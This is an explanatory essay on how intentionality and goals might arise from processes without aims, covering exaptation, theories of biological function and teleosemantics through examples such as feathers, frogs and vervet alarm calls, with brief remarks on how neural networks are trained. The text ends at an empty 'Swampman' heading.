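# How intentions can arise from processes and parts that had none, in evolved and in engineered systems

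## Intentionality, intentions and goal-directed behaviour

Sea turtles swim with their long front flippers and steer with the shorter hind pair. Females also dig nests on shore with their hind flippers, as the Olive Ridley Project's *Five things you did not know about sea turtle nesting until now* explains. An early text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* treats this as a puzzle case, because digging helps a turtle leave offspring, yet "designed for digging" seems the wrong description of a flipper. Biologists call a trait an exaptation when it now serves a use for which selection did not originally shape it. The flipper is not a perfectly clean example, because it is a modified leg and turtles that never took to the sea also dig nests with their hind feet, so the digging is probably older than the flipper. Still, swimming gave the limb its present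 shape, which also works for digging.

A flipper is a body part. Philosophers have asked whether something similar holds for minds: whether beliefs, aims and intentions can come out of processes that have none, and whether they run on parts that first did other work. The question began with evolution and animals. It now also concerns artificial neural networks, programs that engineers train on data instead of writing out rule by rule. It breaks into three claims:

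(a) States with aims or meaning can come from processes that have neither.

(b) Such states can work through structures that arose for other reasons.

(c) Both facts affect when anyone may say that a trained system has a goal.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. The flipper gives (b) only modest support, since a flipper has neither aims nor meaning. An animal's ability to plan might have come only from selection for planning, in which case (a) would be true of it but (b) would not. Someone could also accept both for animals but deny (c), arguing that a goal's origin is irrelevant to whether it exists now.

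### Being about something

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the two meanings of "intentional". In everyday use it means done on purpose, but in philosophy intentionality is the property of being about something, which doesn't require doing anything on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything.

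Franz Brentano, a philosopher and psychologist, revived the medieval term "intentionality" in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* identifies three theses in the passage that made the term famous: that mental states such as loving, judging and desiring are directed at things other than themselves; that these objects have an odd status, which Brentano called intentional inexistence; and that all mental states, and only mental states, have this directedness.

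Scholars still argue over what Brentano meant by inexistence, but an appendix he added in 1911 makes the main difficulty clear. If one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but if someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the point with Poseidon and Santa Claus. Neither exists, yet believing in one is a different state of mind from believing in the other. The object of a belief in Poseidon can't be the believer's *idea* of Poseidon, because an atheist can agree that the idea exists without believing in Poseidon.

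They add that the description of the object matters. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, someone who sits next to Jones also sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will.

These oddities set a standard for claim (a). Unthinking processes leave traces of their causes everywhere, and a footprint can exist only if a foot made it, but people could believe in Poseidon even though he never existed. So an account of how meaning arises has to explain how a physical state can be about something absent or unreal, and how it can be wrong.

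Brentano would have rejected the project. He held that no physical phenomenon exhibits intentionality and that it cannot be reduced to anything physical. If he was right, (a) fails for any purely physical process. Dennett and Haugeland report that philosophers today by no means generally accept his view. Maps and sentences are also awkward for it, because they are physical objects that are clearly about things. The usual reply is that their intentionality is derived from the people who make and use them, whereas a thinker's is original.

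### Intentions, goals and teleonomy

An intention is a state that commits a system to bringing something about and guides its action towards it. Every intention has intentionality, because it is about the thing intended, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. Believing that it is raining, for example, does not commit a person to doing anything. Wanting to do something does not commit a person to doing it either. A person can consistently want to go to a party and want to stay at home on the same evening, but intending to do both would be a mistake.

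Goal-directed behaviour varies with circumstances in ways that keep leading to the same outcome. This definition describes what a system does without specifying what happens inside it. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) takes the two standard marks of such behaviour, plasticity and persistence, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Plasticity means that the system can reach the outcome by different paths and from different starting points. Persistence means that it makes internal adjustments to stay on course when disturbed. Nagel's example was the human body keeping the water content of its blood at about 90%.

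Biologists long felt uneasy about such talk because it seemed to make a future outcome cause present events. Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist, remarked that his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, to make clear that recognising end-directedness "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011). Aristotle probably never held this view, though it is still associated with him. Teleonomy is end-directedness without foresight. The word distinguishes the products of evolution from the process. As Okasha explains, a Darwinian must deny that evolution has a goal, but can still accept that a well-adapted animal's behaviour is goal-directed.

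A thermostat shows how little goal-directed behaviour requires. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, but the room returns to about the same temperature as long as the boiler can keep up. For the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, purpose was nothing more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its revision of February 2026, quotes their phrase from 1943, "purpose controlled by feed-back". The number on the dial is about a temperature, though on the usual view only because people made it and read it that way. The device has no intentions. Whether to call it teleonomic is a matter of taste, since Pittendrigh wrote of all end-directed systems but biologists mostly keep the word for organisms.

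The nesting turtle is a harder case. Her coming ashore is as clear an example of teleonomic behaviour as any, and the sequence that follows reliably puts eggs under sand. But Tiwari and Silveira (2001), in *Caretta caretta (Loggerhead Sea Turtle). Abnormal Nesting Behavior*, describe loggerhead nesting as very stereotyped, with outside stimuli that can move the animal from one phase to the next. She apparently stops digging and starts laying once her hind flippers have come up without sand at least twice in a row. On a beach in Bahia, Brazil, they recorded two females that laid eggs, began to cover them, stopped, and went back to laying, about five times in one case and nine in the other. They could not tell what caused this.

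The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, reported that an olive ridley turtle that had lost its hind flippers tried to dig in at least ten places over about two hours, then returned to the sea. It showed persistence but very little plasticity. One injured animal proves nothing by itself, but taken together these observations fit a chain of triggered routines better than a plan. The turtle may still have inner states that are about the sand or the nest. Whether it does depends on what it takes for a state to be about something.

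A person with a dentist's appointment on Thursday has everything the other two examples lack. She intends to go from the moment she agrees to, days before she acts on that intention. Because of it, she won't plan lunch across town at that hour, and she will look for a bus if her train is cancelled. Her thought is about the appointment even if the dentist has fallen ill and it won't take place. Natural selection shaped the memory and legs she uses to get there, but not for keeping dental appointments.

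Her case also shows that a person can have an intention without any goal-directed behaviour, since before Thursday she has the intention but has not acted on it. Okasha notes that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it or swap it for another, so persistence and plasticity describe much human action poorly. In his view, people count as goal-directed because they represent the goal internally.

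Behaviour alone often doesn't determine what a system's goal is, or whether it has one. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and after any nudge, yet almost nobody would say it has a goal. Nagel had to add a further condition to exclude the marble, and Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. A salmon heading for the stream where it hatched raises the opposite problem. If the stream has dried up, the fish still seems to be aiming for it, but feedback can no longer guide it there. This is close to Brentano's problem of how something can be directed at an object that does not exist.

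Okasha thinks that goal-directedness is a real kind of thing in nature only if its various cases share something internal. The best candidate he finds is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If no such common factor is found, people may be projecting goals onto nature, which would fit the psychological evidence that humans, from an early age, see purpose where there is none. His argument seems sound against attempts to infer goals from behaviour alone. "Goal-directed" can still be used more loosely to describe behaviour, as long as it isn't taken to establish what is inside the system.

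Goals also differ from selected functions, which are the effects for which selection or learning kept earlier copies of a trait. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out that experiments with artificial light can show that they are tracking light intensity. Okasha, correcting the biology in Wright's example, thinks that selection probably kept the behaviour because it goes along with something else, such as avoiding predators. What a behaviour homes in on can therefore differ from the reason it exists. The same could presumably happen in a trained network, in which case knowing what the network was trained for would not be enough to know its goal.

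### Weak and strong emergence

People often say that minds or goals "emerge", a word with a weak and a strong sense. A property emerges weakly when no part of a system has it, but the parts and their arrangement explain why the whole does. For example, a thermostat's switch and a boiler can hold a room at 20 degrees when they are connected in a loop, though neither can do so alone. Anyone who knows how each one works and how they are connected can see why.

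A property emerges strongly when even complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement would not explain it. Someone who agreed with Brentano that intentionality is irreducible, but also thought that minds come from matter, would need strong emergence. The vitalists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held a similar view about life. They thought that physical properties could not explain the goal-directed organisation of living things and that special vital forces must also be at work.

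The dispute over the three claims is mostly about the weak sense of emergence. Philosophers who derive meaning from natural selection and researchers who look for goals inside neural networks both expect an explanation in terms of parts and their history, though they disagree about which parts matter and how much of the history does. Some philosophers instead ground intentionality in consciousness, and they may want something stronger. Calling a property weakly emergent implies only that an explanation exists, even if no one has found it.

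### Selection and training

Feedback explains how an existing system reaches an end, but not how the system came to exist. For organisms, natural selection explains that. Individuals in a population differ, their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. The biologist Williams, in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, writes that selection acts on a gene "on one basis only", which is how effective the gene is, on average, in producing individuals that spread it through later generations. This process involves no foresight. A variant spreads because of what earlier copies did in the conditions they met, and mutations do not arise because they will be useful. When conditions change, selection can act only on existing variants, which is one reason old parts end up with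 new uses.

The training of a neural network is also a long run of small changes without foresight, though the mechanism is different. A network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on some examples and scores the result with a formula called the loss, which is high when the output is bad. It then works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

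new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The program repeats this many times. Each step depends on the slope at the current weights, calculated from the current examples, and in many versions also on a running average of earlier slopes. The procedure contains no representation of the finished network, and it does not build a structure now because that structure will be useful later.

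Language models, the networks behind chatbots, usually go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The result is called a base model, which continues text and has had no other training. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further, on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions, or by reward. In training by reward, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or another program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Claim (b) is relevant to language models because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so whatever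 it produces has to come out of structures that first served to predict text.

Engineers choose the objective a network is trained on, such as predicting text or giving answers that earn a reward, whereas nobody decided that leaving offspring should be what counts in evolution. Animal breeding lies somewhere between the two, since the breeder picks the parents but takes whatever variation turns up. This difference matters for claims about a network's goals because training, unlike evolution, starts in a world that already contains intentions. The update rule has no foresight, but the people who run it have some, so a sceptic about (a) can fairly suspect that any aim found in a network derives from theirs. However, engineers who choose next-word prediction choose only how the network is scored. They do not choose the internal structures that will do the predicting, and often do not understand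 them even after training has produced them.

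## What function a reused trait has

Wing feathers help birds fly, but if feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, there are two answers to what a feather is for. For a long time, biologists used the word "adaptation" for both. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) describes the confusion between biologists who called a feature an adaptation only if natural selection had built it for the job it now does, and those who meant any feature that helps its owner survive and reproduce today, whatever its origin.

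The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba reserved "adaptation" for features that selection built for their present role. They coined "exaptation" for other useful features, which had no name. Charles Darwin had already described an example. A young mammal's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps the head pass through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin concluded that unfused skulls came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them in birth.

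### Two routes to a new use

An exaptation can start out as a trait with some other function, or as a by-product with no function at all.

Feathers are the standard example of a trait that changed function. Gould and Vrba use an account from other researchers, without vouching for it, in which feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and those arms later proved good for flying. They also wrote that finding a small, running, feathered ancestor of birds would show that feathers did not begin as adaptations for flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly. This is good evidence that feathers were used for flight only later, but it doesn't establish that they first provided warmth.

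Gould and Vrba use the spotted hyena as an example of a by-product. Females have a clitoris as large as a penis and a false scrotum. When two hyenas of a clan meet again after wandering alone, they sniff each other's genitals for 10 to 15 seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred that the female organs had evolved for this ceremony. Gould and Vrba thought it more likely that the organs came from high levels of male hormones, which might also explain why females are larger than males and dominate them. The ceremony would then have made use of organs that already existed. A 1979 study had found as much of these hormones in the blood of females as of males, while females of two related species had much less and lacked the unusual organs. This fits Gould and Vrba's account, but they admitted that selection for the organs could instead have raised the hormones. In either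 case, their main point holds that the present use of a trait doesn't reveal how it arose.

Gould and Vrba believed that by-products were the neglected source of exaptations and the more important one. According to *Approaching a semiotics of exaptation* (Weible, 2013), the biologist Edwin Arnold thought instead that relatively few exaptations began as traits with no use, and that far more began as traits that already had one. He divided the traits that already had a use by whether the new use joins the old one or replaces it. Weible's example of a new use joining an old one is a coin, which is still money when people use it to scratch lottery tickets.

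The black heron of Africa has added a use for its wings in this way. It flies like other birds, but it also stands in shallow water and spreads its wings into a canopy so that it can see fish in the shade. Its wings don't seem to differ from those of close relatives that never hunt like this. Gould and Vrba therefore call the wing an exaptation for fishing, but they call the inherited nerve and muscle control that produces the posture an adaptation for it. The distinction also matters for minds, because a new way of controlling an old part can have a function that the part lacks.

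Gould and Vrba proposed a rule: "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects." By this rule, flight is only an effect of the basic feather, no matter how long birds have depended on it. Later changes that made feathers better for flying are adaptations, and flight is their function.

Critics found the term "exaptation" unhelpful. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) argues that a change of function is an ordinary part of adaptation and needs no special word. Its example is the penguin's wing, a flying wing that selection modified for swimming. The earliest known penguins already swam and could not fly, but their bodies were less specialised for swimming. The argument has some merit, since nearly every adaptation is a modified version of an older structure, and it is hard to say how much modification turns an exaptation into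 an adaptation. The word is still useful as a reminder that a trait's present use may not explain its origin. The rule about functions is harder to defend, and whether it is right depends on what a function is.

### Six theories of function

Philosophers disagree about whether a trait's past matters to its function and, if so, how much of the past counts.

On the selected-function account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection kept earlier copies of it. *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Artiga) gives the example of the kidney, whose function is to filter waste from the blood because selection favoured kidneys for doing that. In an early version from 1973, quoted in Tugby's *Teleology*, Larry Wright says that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. This definition also covers a chair, which is there because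 people wanted something comfortable to sit on.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the theory further. Critics objected that two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey already knew what the heart was for, so the meaning of "function" can't involve natural selection. Millikan replies in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that she is not analysing what people mean by the word. Her definition is closer to a theoretical one, like defining water as H₂O, which chemists can do even though people talked about water long before chemistry.

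In 1994 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restricted the theory to recent history, so that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it lately. Consider the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness. Eyes spread among their ancestors because they allowed sight, but selection has long since stopped maintaining them for that, so on this account seeing is no longer their function.

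(3) Under the philosopher Justin Garson's theory of generalised selected function, a trait can get its function from any process in which some members of a population last longer, or leave more copies, than others because of what they do. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, compete in this way in a developing brain, and which ones persist depends partly on their activity. If a synapse outlasted its rivals because of some effect, that effect is its function, acquired within one animal's lifetime. The theory needs a definition of a population, because hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson requires that the members affect one another's chances, which synapses do and pebbles mostly don't.

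(4) The role-function account comes from Cummins (1975), *Functional Analysis*, and makes no reference to history. A researcher picks something the whole system can do and explains it by what the parts can do and how they fit together. A part's function, relative to that explanation, is whatever the part contributes to it. Tugby repeats Cummins's example of the contractile vacuole, a small pouch in some single-celled organisms, whose function is to get rid of excess water.

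Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) base function on an organism's ability to maintain itself. On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, keeps the body supplied with blood, and the body keeps the heart alive. The system must also have parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax, but it has no such division of labour, so the account doesn't assign functions to its parts.

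(6) Christopher Boorse's goal-contribution account held that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* defends a more recent version, in which a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's biological goals. The goals it lists are survival, development, reproduction and helping others.

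### Feathers at three times

A simplified history of feathers makes the theories easier to compare. At first, feathers only insulate, and selection has kept them for many generations because they do. Then one feathered animal jumps from a branch to escape a predator, spreads its arms and glides to safety, which none of its ancestors had done. After many generations in which better fliers leave more offspring, its descendants can fly, and their feathers still keep them warm.

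| Theory | When feathers only insulate | At the first glide | After long selection for flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Vrba's rule | Insulation is the function | Insulation is the function, gliding an effect | Flight is an effect of the original feather, and the function of later changes to it |
| Selected function | Insulation | Insulation | Insulation and flight |
| Recent history | Insulation | Insulation | Flight, and insulation if selection has recently kept feathers for warmth |
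| Generalised selected function | Insulation | Insulation | Insulation and flight |
| Role function | Insulation, in explaining how the animal stays warm | Also gliding, in explaining how it glides | Both, each relative to an explanation |
| Self-maintenance | Insulation | Also gliding, if it helps to keep the animal going | Both, as long as both help |
| Recent goal contribution | Insulation | Also gliding, but only once feathers help with it regularly | Both, as long as both serve a biological goal regularly |

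All the theories give feathers the same function at the first stage, because the effect that made feathers spread is also what they do for the animal then. When an animal first glides, theories that require a history of selection give its feathers no new function, because no earlier feather survived by helping an animal to glide. Theories based on a trait's present effects can count gliding as a function immediately, or after a few more glides.

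The generalised theory assigns feathers the same functions as the ordinary theory does, but it may assign different functions to parts of the brain. If the animal keeps practising, and the brain connections that steer a good glide persist while competing ones disappear, then within the animal's lifetime those connections acquire the function of steering glides, although the feathers they control still have only the function of insulation.

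Once feathers have long been selected for flight, nearly every theory counts flight as one of their functions. Gould and Vrba are the exception, because they define a feather's function by what selection originally built it for. On the selected-function theory, a trait's function is whatever selection kept earlier copies of it for, and selection has kept flight feathers because of flight, even where it left their basic design alone. This weakens the common objection that exaptations are counterexamples to the theory. Tugby raises this objection, and his cases include one of Boorse's favourite examples, the sea turtle that digs a nest. But a female that can't dig is likely to leave few offspring, so selection has probably kept hind flippers able to dig, even if it did not first shape them for digging. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks that the original selection permanently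 settles a trait's function.

### Useful traits on their first appearance

The first glide is a difficulty for the selected-function theory, though. Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium with a new mutation that allows it to digest a new kind of sugar. The bacterium survives because of this ability, yet under the theory the trait has no function, because there are no earlier copies that selection could have kept. Many philosophers find that hard to believe.

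A defender can accept the result and explain why it is less odd than it sounds. Tugby discusses Garson's distinction between why a trait is there and what it does. The new trait digests sugar, which explains why later bacteria have it but not why the first bacterium does, since the first got it through a copying error. If a function is supposed to explain why a trait exists, then it is right that the first bacterium's trait has none, even though the trait is useful.

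Some lucky benefits shouldn't count as functions. Dong and Piccinini imagine a person whose headache sends them to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The headache saved their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. Every theory of function needs some way to exclude such cases, and one way is to require a history of selection.

The delay can also be short. Buller, another philosopher, distinguishes a strong version of the historical theory from a weak one, which he prefers. On the weak version, a trait needs only to have helped its earlier bearers to reproduce and so pass it on, even if selection never favoured it over a rival variant. The bacterium's daughters would then have a trait with a function, perhaps within the hour.

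Dong and Piccinini hold the opposite view, that the mutation has a function immediately because it contributes to survival. They also require a function to be performed regularly and reliably, which excludes the headache. These two claims are in tension. A bacterium that lives on the new sugar uses its ability all the time, so it easily meets the requirement, but it is less clear whether feathers meet it after a single glide. If "regularly" refers to a track record, the feathers gain their new function only after a number of glides, so this theory also depends on the past, though only the very recent past. If it refers to what the feathers *would* do in similar situations, they could have the function from the start, but someone then has to specify which situations count.

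### Parts that no longer work

Role functions have the opposite weakness. A badly diseased heart can't pump blood, and neither can a wooden spoon, but only the heart is defective. If a part's function is whatever it can contribute, a heart that can't pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it doesn't count as defective. A major theme of Millikan's paper is that theories of function that ignore history handle such cases badly. She defines function by history instead of present abilities, so on her theory a heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump.

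The role theory also allows too many functions. Cummins noticed that a beating heart makes the circulatory system noisy, though making noise isn't the heart's function. If he had defined a part's function as whatever it contributes to the function of the larger system, that system would need a function too, which would depend on a still larger system, and so on. According to Tugby, Cummins stopped the regress by letting the researcher's interests determine which capacity needs explaining. But functions then seem to depend on what somebody is curious about. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, whom Tugby quotes, object that living things would have had the same functions even if nobody had been around to take an interest in them.

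One reply about malfunction, which Dong and Piccinini attribute to Brandon Conley (2023), is that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. Boorse gives a statistical reply, that a diseased heart is defective because hearts typically pump. But if an epidemic stopped most hearts, failure would be typical and the stopped hearts would still be defective, so Boorse compares parts over a longer period. He points out that if the earth went dark for two days, nobody would say that human eyes had stopped being for seeing. Tugby reports that Boorse's period seems to range from two lifetimes to a thousand years.

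These replies are reasonable, but they all use a group the part belongs to as the standard for judging it, and Boorse's also relies on the group's past. A theory of malfunction that relies only on present facts is hard to find. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that scientists who explain how bodies and brains work already use an idea of normal function, along with a more minimal one, and that neither is the notion Cummins originally defined. That seems right for medicine, where doctors need to know when an organ is failing, but someone who only wants to know how the heron shades the water doesn't need a standard for failure.

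The recent-history and self-maintenance theories have awkward cases too. Selection can maintain a trait only if the trait varies. If every bird in a population has had equally good flight feathers for a long time, selection has not recently maintained those feathers. On the recent-history theory, flight would then no longer be a function of the feathers, even though the birds would still be flying with them. The self-maintenance theory has trouble with feathers that only attract mates, since these help to produce offspring but do not help keep the bird alive. Its defenders answer that parents and offspring can count as one system that maintains itself across generations.

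No single theory of function covers everything people use the word to mean. A trait's selected function explains why the trait is there and what counts as its failure, while its role function explains what it contributes now. A feather can have both kinds of function without contradiction, as long as nobody infers one from the other.

### When a reused part acquires a new goal

A reused trait's function matters for intentions because goals may depend on functions. Okasha's best candidate for what goal-directed systems have in common was an inner state that represents the goal, and some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. If they are right, a theory of function also explains when a reused mechanism acquires a new goal.

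Suppose the circuit that steers the gliding animal's arms originally served to grab insects. On the selected-function theory, it can't have the goal of reaching a landing place until the animal's descendants inherit a circuit that selection kept for gliding. On Garson's theory, practice could be enough to give it that goal. On the self-maintenance theory, it might acquire the goal on the first successful escape. On the role theory, it could have the goal at once, but only relative to an explanation someone chooses to give.

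Human intentions make the slow answers look implausible. The woman with the dentist's appointment can intend to go before any descendants of hers have kept appointments. Gould and Vrba thought that most of what the human brain now does to help people survive is exaptation. By their rule, keeping appointments would then probably be an effect of her brain, not a function. If she still intends to go, either the rule is wrong or an intention does not need a function of that kind.

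The role theory lets a reused trait gain a new function quickly enough, but it makes functions depend on the interests of whoever is explaining them. A person's intention to see the dentist surely doesn't depend on anyone else's interest in her.

Goal contribution has a different problem. It defines functions by goals, so using it to explain where goals come from is circular unless some goals can be identified without mentioning functions. Tugby accepts that functions ultimately depend on goals and argues that goal-directedness is a real feature of the world that can't be reduced to anything else. That would count against claim (a), which says that aims can come from processes without any. Dong and Piccinini can avoid the circle with their list of goals that populations must pursue to continue existing. But people also intend things that serve none of these goals, such as finishing a crossword.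 A theory with only those goals could explain what a person's heart and eyes are for and still leave out much of what she intends.

A theory that bases intentions on functions therefore needs functions that can arise within a lifetime, and sometimes within a minute. Learning could supply some of them. Millikan also allows derived functions. A new state can get one from an older mechanism whose function is to produce states of that kind, even if no state exactly like it has existed before.

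## How selection could give a state its meaning, including new meanings

Maps and sentences may get their meaning from the people who use them, but not all thoughts can, because interpreting something already requires thought. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau asks how an arrangement of neurons could represent that Saturn has forty-five moons.

According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Most versions rely on selected functions. If one of these versions is right, claim (a) is true of meaning, because natural selection has no thoughts from which the meaning could come.

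### How failure makes room for error

The simpler theory that a state represents whatever causes it can't account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby, but one day a small fox causes it. On the simpler theory, her belief is then about a cat or a small fox, so she is right. Anything else that caused the belief would also become part of what it was about.

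Functions solve this problem because a thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does. Teleosemantics applies this idea to states inside an animal and to signals between animals:

1. Natural selection has kept some mechanisms because they produced or used states that matched conditions in the world.
2. Such a mechanism can fail at what selection kept it for.
3. If the failure leaves a state that doesn't match the condition it should have matched, the state misrepresents the world.
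4. Only a state that is about something can misrepresent it.
5. So natural selection, which is not about anything, can produce states that are about things and can be true or false.

The "should" in step 3 is about what something is for, as in "a heart should pump", rather than about morality.

The argument also partly answers Brentano's difficulty about things that don't exist. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry imagines a detector that normally goes into a certain state when something red is present. If it goes into that state when nothing red is there, the state is about a red thing that doesn't exist. Belief in Poseidon needs further explanation, because there was never a Poseidon to detect. The usual suggestion is that people build such ideas from simpler ones, like those of a man and the sea, though philosophers disagree about whether that can work in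 general.

Anyone who accepts selected functions will find steps 1 and 2 easy to accept. Most of the controversy is about step 3, which requires explaining which condition a state should have matched and why a mismatch is an error about the world instead of just a breakdown.

### Alarm calls, bacteria and two other theories

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call, they run into trees. The eagle call makes them look up or run into bushes, and the snake call makes them stand on their hind legs and search the grass. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of the calls to wild vervets in Kenya and found that they tended to respond in these ways even when no predator was around.

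On Millikan's theory, every representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to each other. Here, the producer is the monkey that calls and the consumers are the monkeys that hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory with beavers, which warn each other by slapping the water with their tails, but the same reasoning applies to vervets. Selection presumably kept the habit of hiding at the eagle call because it saved monkeys from eagles. Hiding could do this only when an eagle was nearby, and according to Millikan, that condition is what the call represents. The meaning also depends on when and where the call is made, so the same sound an hour later means that an eagle is nearby at that later time.

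Even if most eagle calls were false alarms, they would still be about eagles, as long as the true ones explain why the habit lasted. Young vervets sometimes give the eagle call for harmless birds, and on this theory they are wrong when they do. The call both reports an eagle and tells the others to hide, which makes it what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation. None of this requires the caller to intend to warn anyone, so the call could have intentionality even if the caller had no intention.

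Fred Dretske's account of meaning started from information instead of use. In his sense, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only if, under certain background conditions, it never rings without one. Indication therefore can't be wrong. Dretske allowed for error by proposing that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

He saw a problem with this in some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, which directs the bacteria down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then pointed the wrong way if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

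In 1986, Dretske argued that a creature has definite representations only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. This seems too strict, since it would exclude whatever an animal perceives from birth, and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

Neander's theory of perception is also based on how an animal produces a state, but it doesn't require perfect reliability. On this theory, a perceptual state represents the kind of thing the perceptual system was selected to respond to. An eye responds to an object by responding to light from it, and both responses helped the animal's ancestors. Neander argues that the state is about the object because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

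### What the frog's signal is about

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Usually this is an insect, which the frog eats. Jerry Fodor argued that if all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's surroundings were flies, selection would favour snapping at flies exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Selection would then not determine whether the signal in the frog's brain was about flies or about small, dark, moving things.

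The standard reply is that selection favours a trait for the effects that helped. That explains why making noise isn't a heart's function, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because two properties of the prey help explain why frogs have the mechanism. Its small, dark, moving appearance triggered the snap, and its nutritional value made the snap worthwhile.

Millikan and Neander therefore disagree about what the signal means. For Millikan, it means that frog food is present, because the tongue mechanism fed the frog only when there was food. For Neander, it means that something small, dark and moving is present, because the frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value and selection can't have kept an ability they never had. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. The frog can still be wrong on Neander's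 account, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

Other philosophers propose that the signal is about small, dark, moving food, or about flies as a natural kind. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* holds that Millikan's framework removes only some of the indeterminacy, and tries to combine the framework with the natural-kind proposal. Daniel Dennett thinks that a frog's signal can be indeterminate without this being a problem for the theory.

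Dennett's view seems right for frogs. Each of these candidate meanings allows some errors, so the argument from failure holds even if nobody can choose between them. His view is harder to accept when the dispute is about what an animal wants. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look at it. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection has kept the kimu's sensitivity to red for this reason alone. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it.

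It is hard to believe that the animals were trying to avoid snorf all along, since they may never have seen one and couldn't recognise one if they did. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that they see red. This fits with how we usually judge what someone wants, by checking whether they still go for it when it is separated from the things that normally accompany it. As with the plankton that track light, the reason selection kept the behaviour is a poor guide to what the animal is after.

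### Whether a function is enough for content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object to step 3 itself. They accept that selection can tune an animal to its surroundings, but they think the resulting relation to the world falls short of real content. A tree's rings correlate with its age without being true or false about it. Giving such a correlation a function might add only the possibility of malfunction.

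Mann and Pain (2022) point out in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection sets two separate conditions for content. The first is that content can be true or false. The second is intensionality, which means that it matters how a thing is described, as with Jones and the Mad Strangler. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first condition and doesn't have to meet the second.

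This reply is good but incomplete. A vervet's call can be wrong about whether there is an eagle, even if nothing settles whether it represents the bird as an eagle or as a thing that eats monkeys. But human intentions depend on how their objects are described. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta and did not intend to marry his mother, though Jocasta was his mother. A theory that explains how the call can be true or false does not yet explain what Oedipus intended.

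### Swampman

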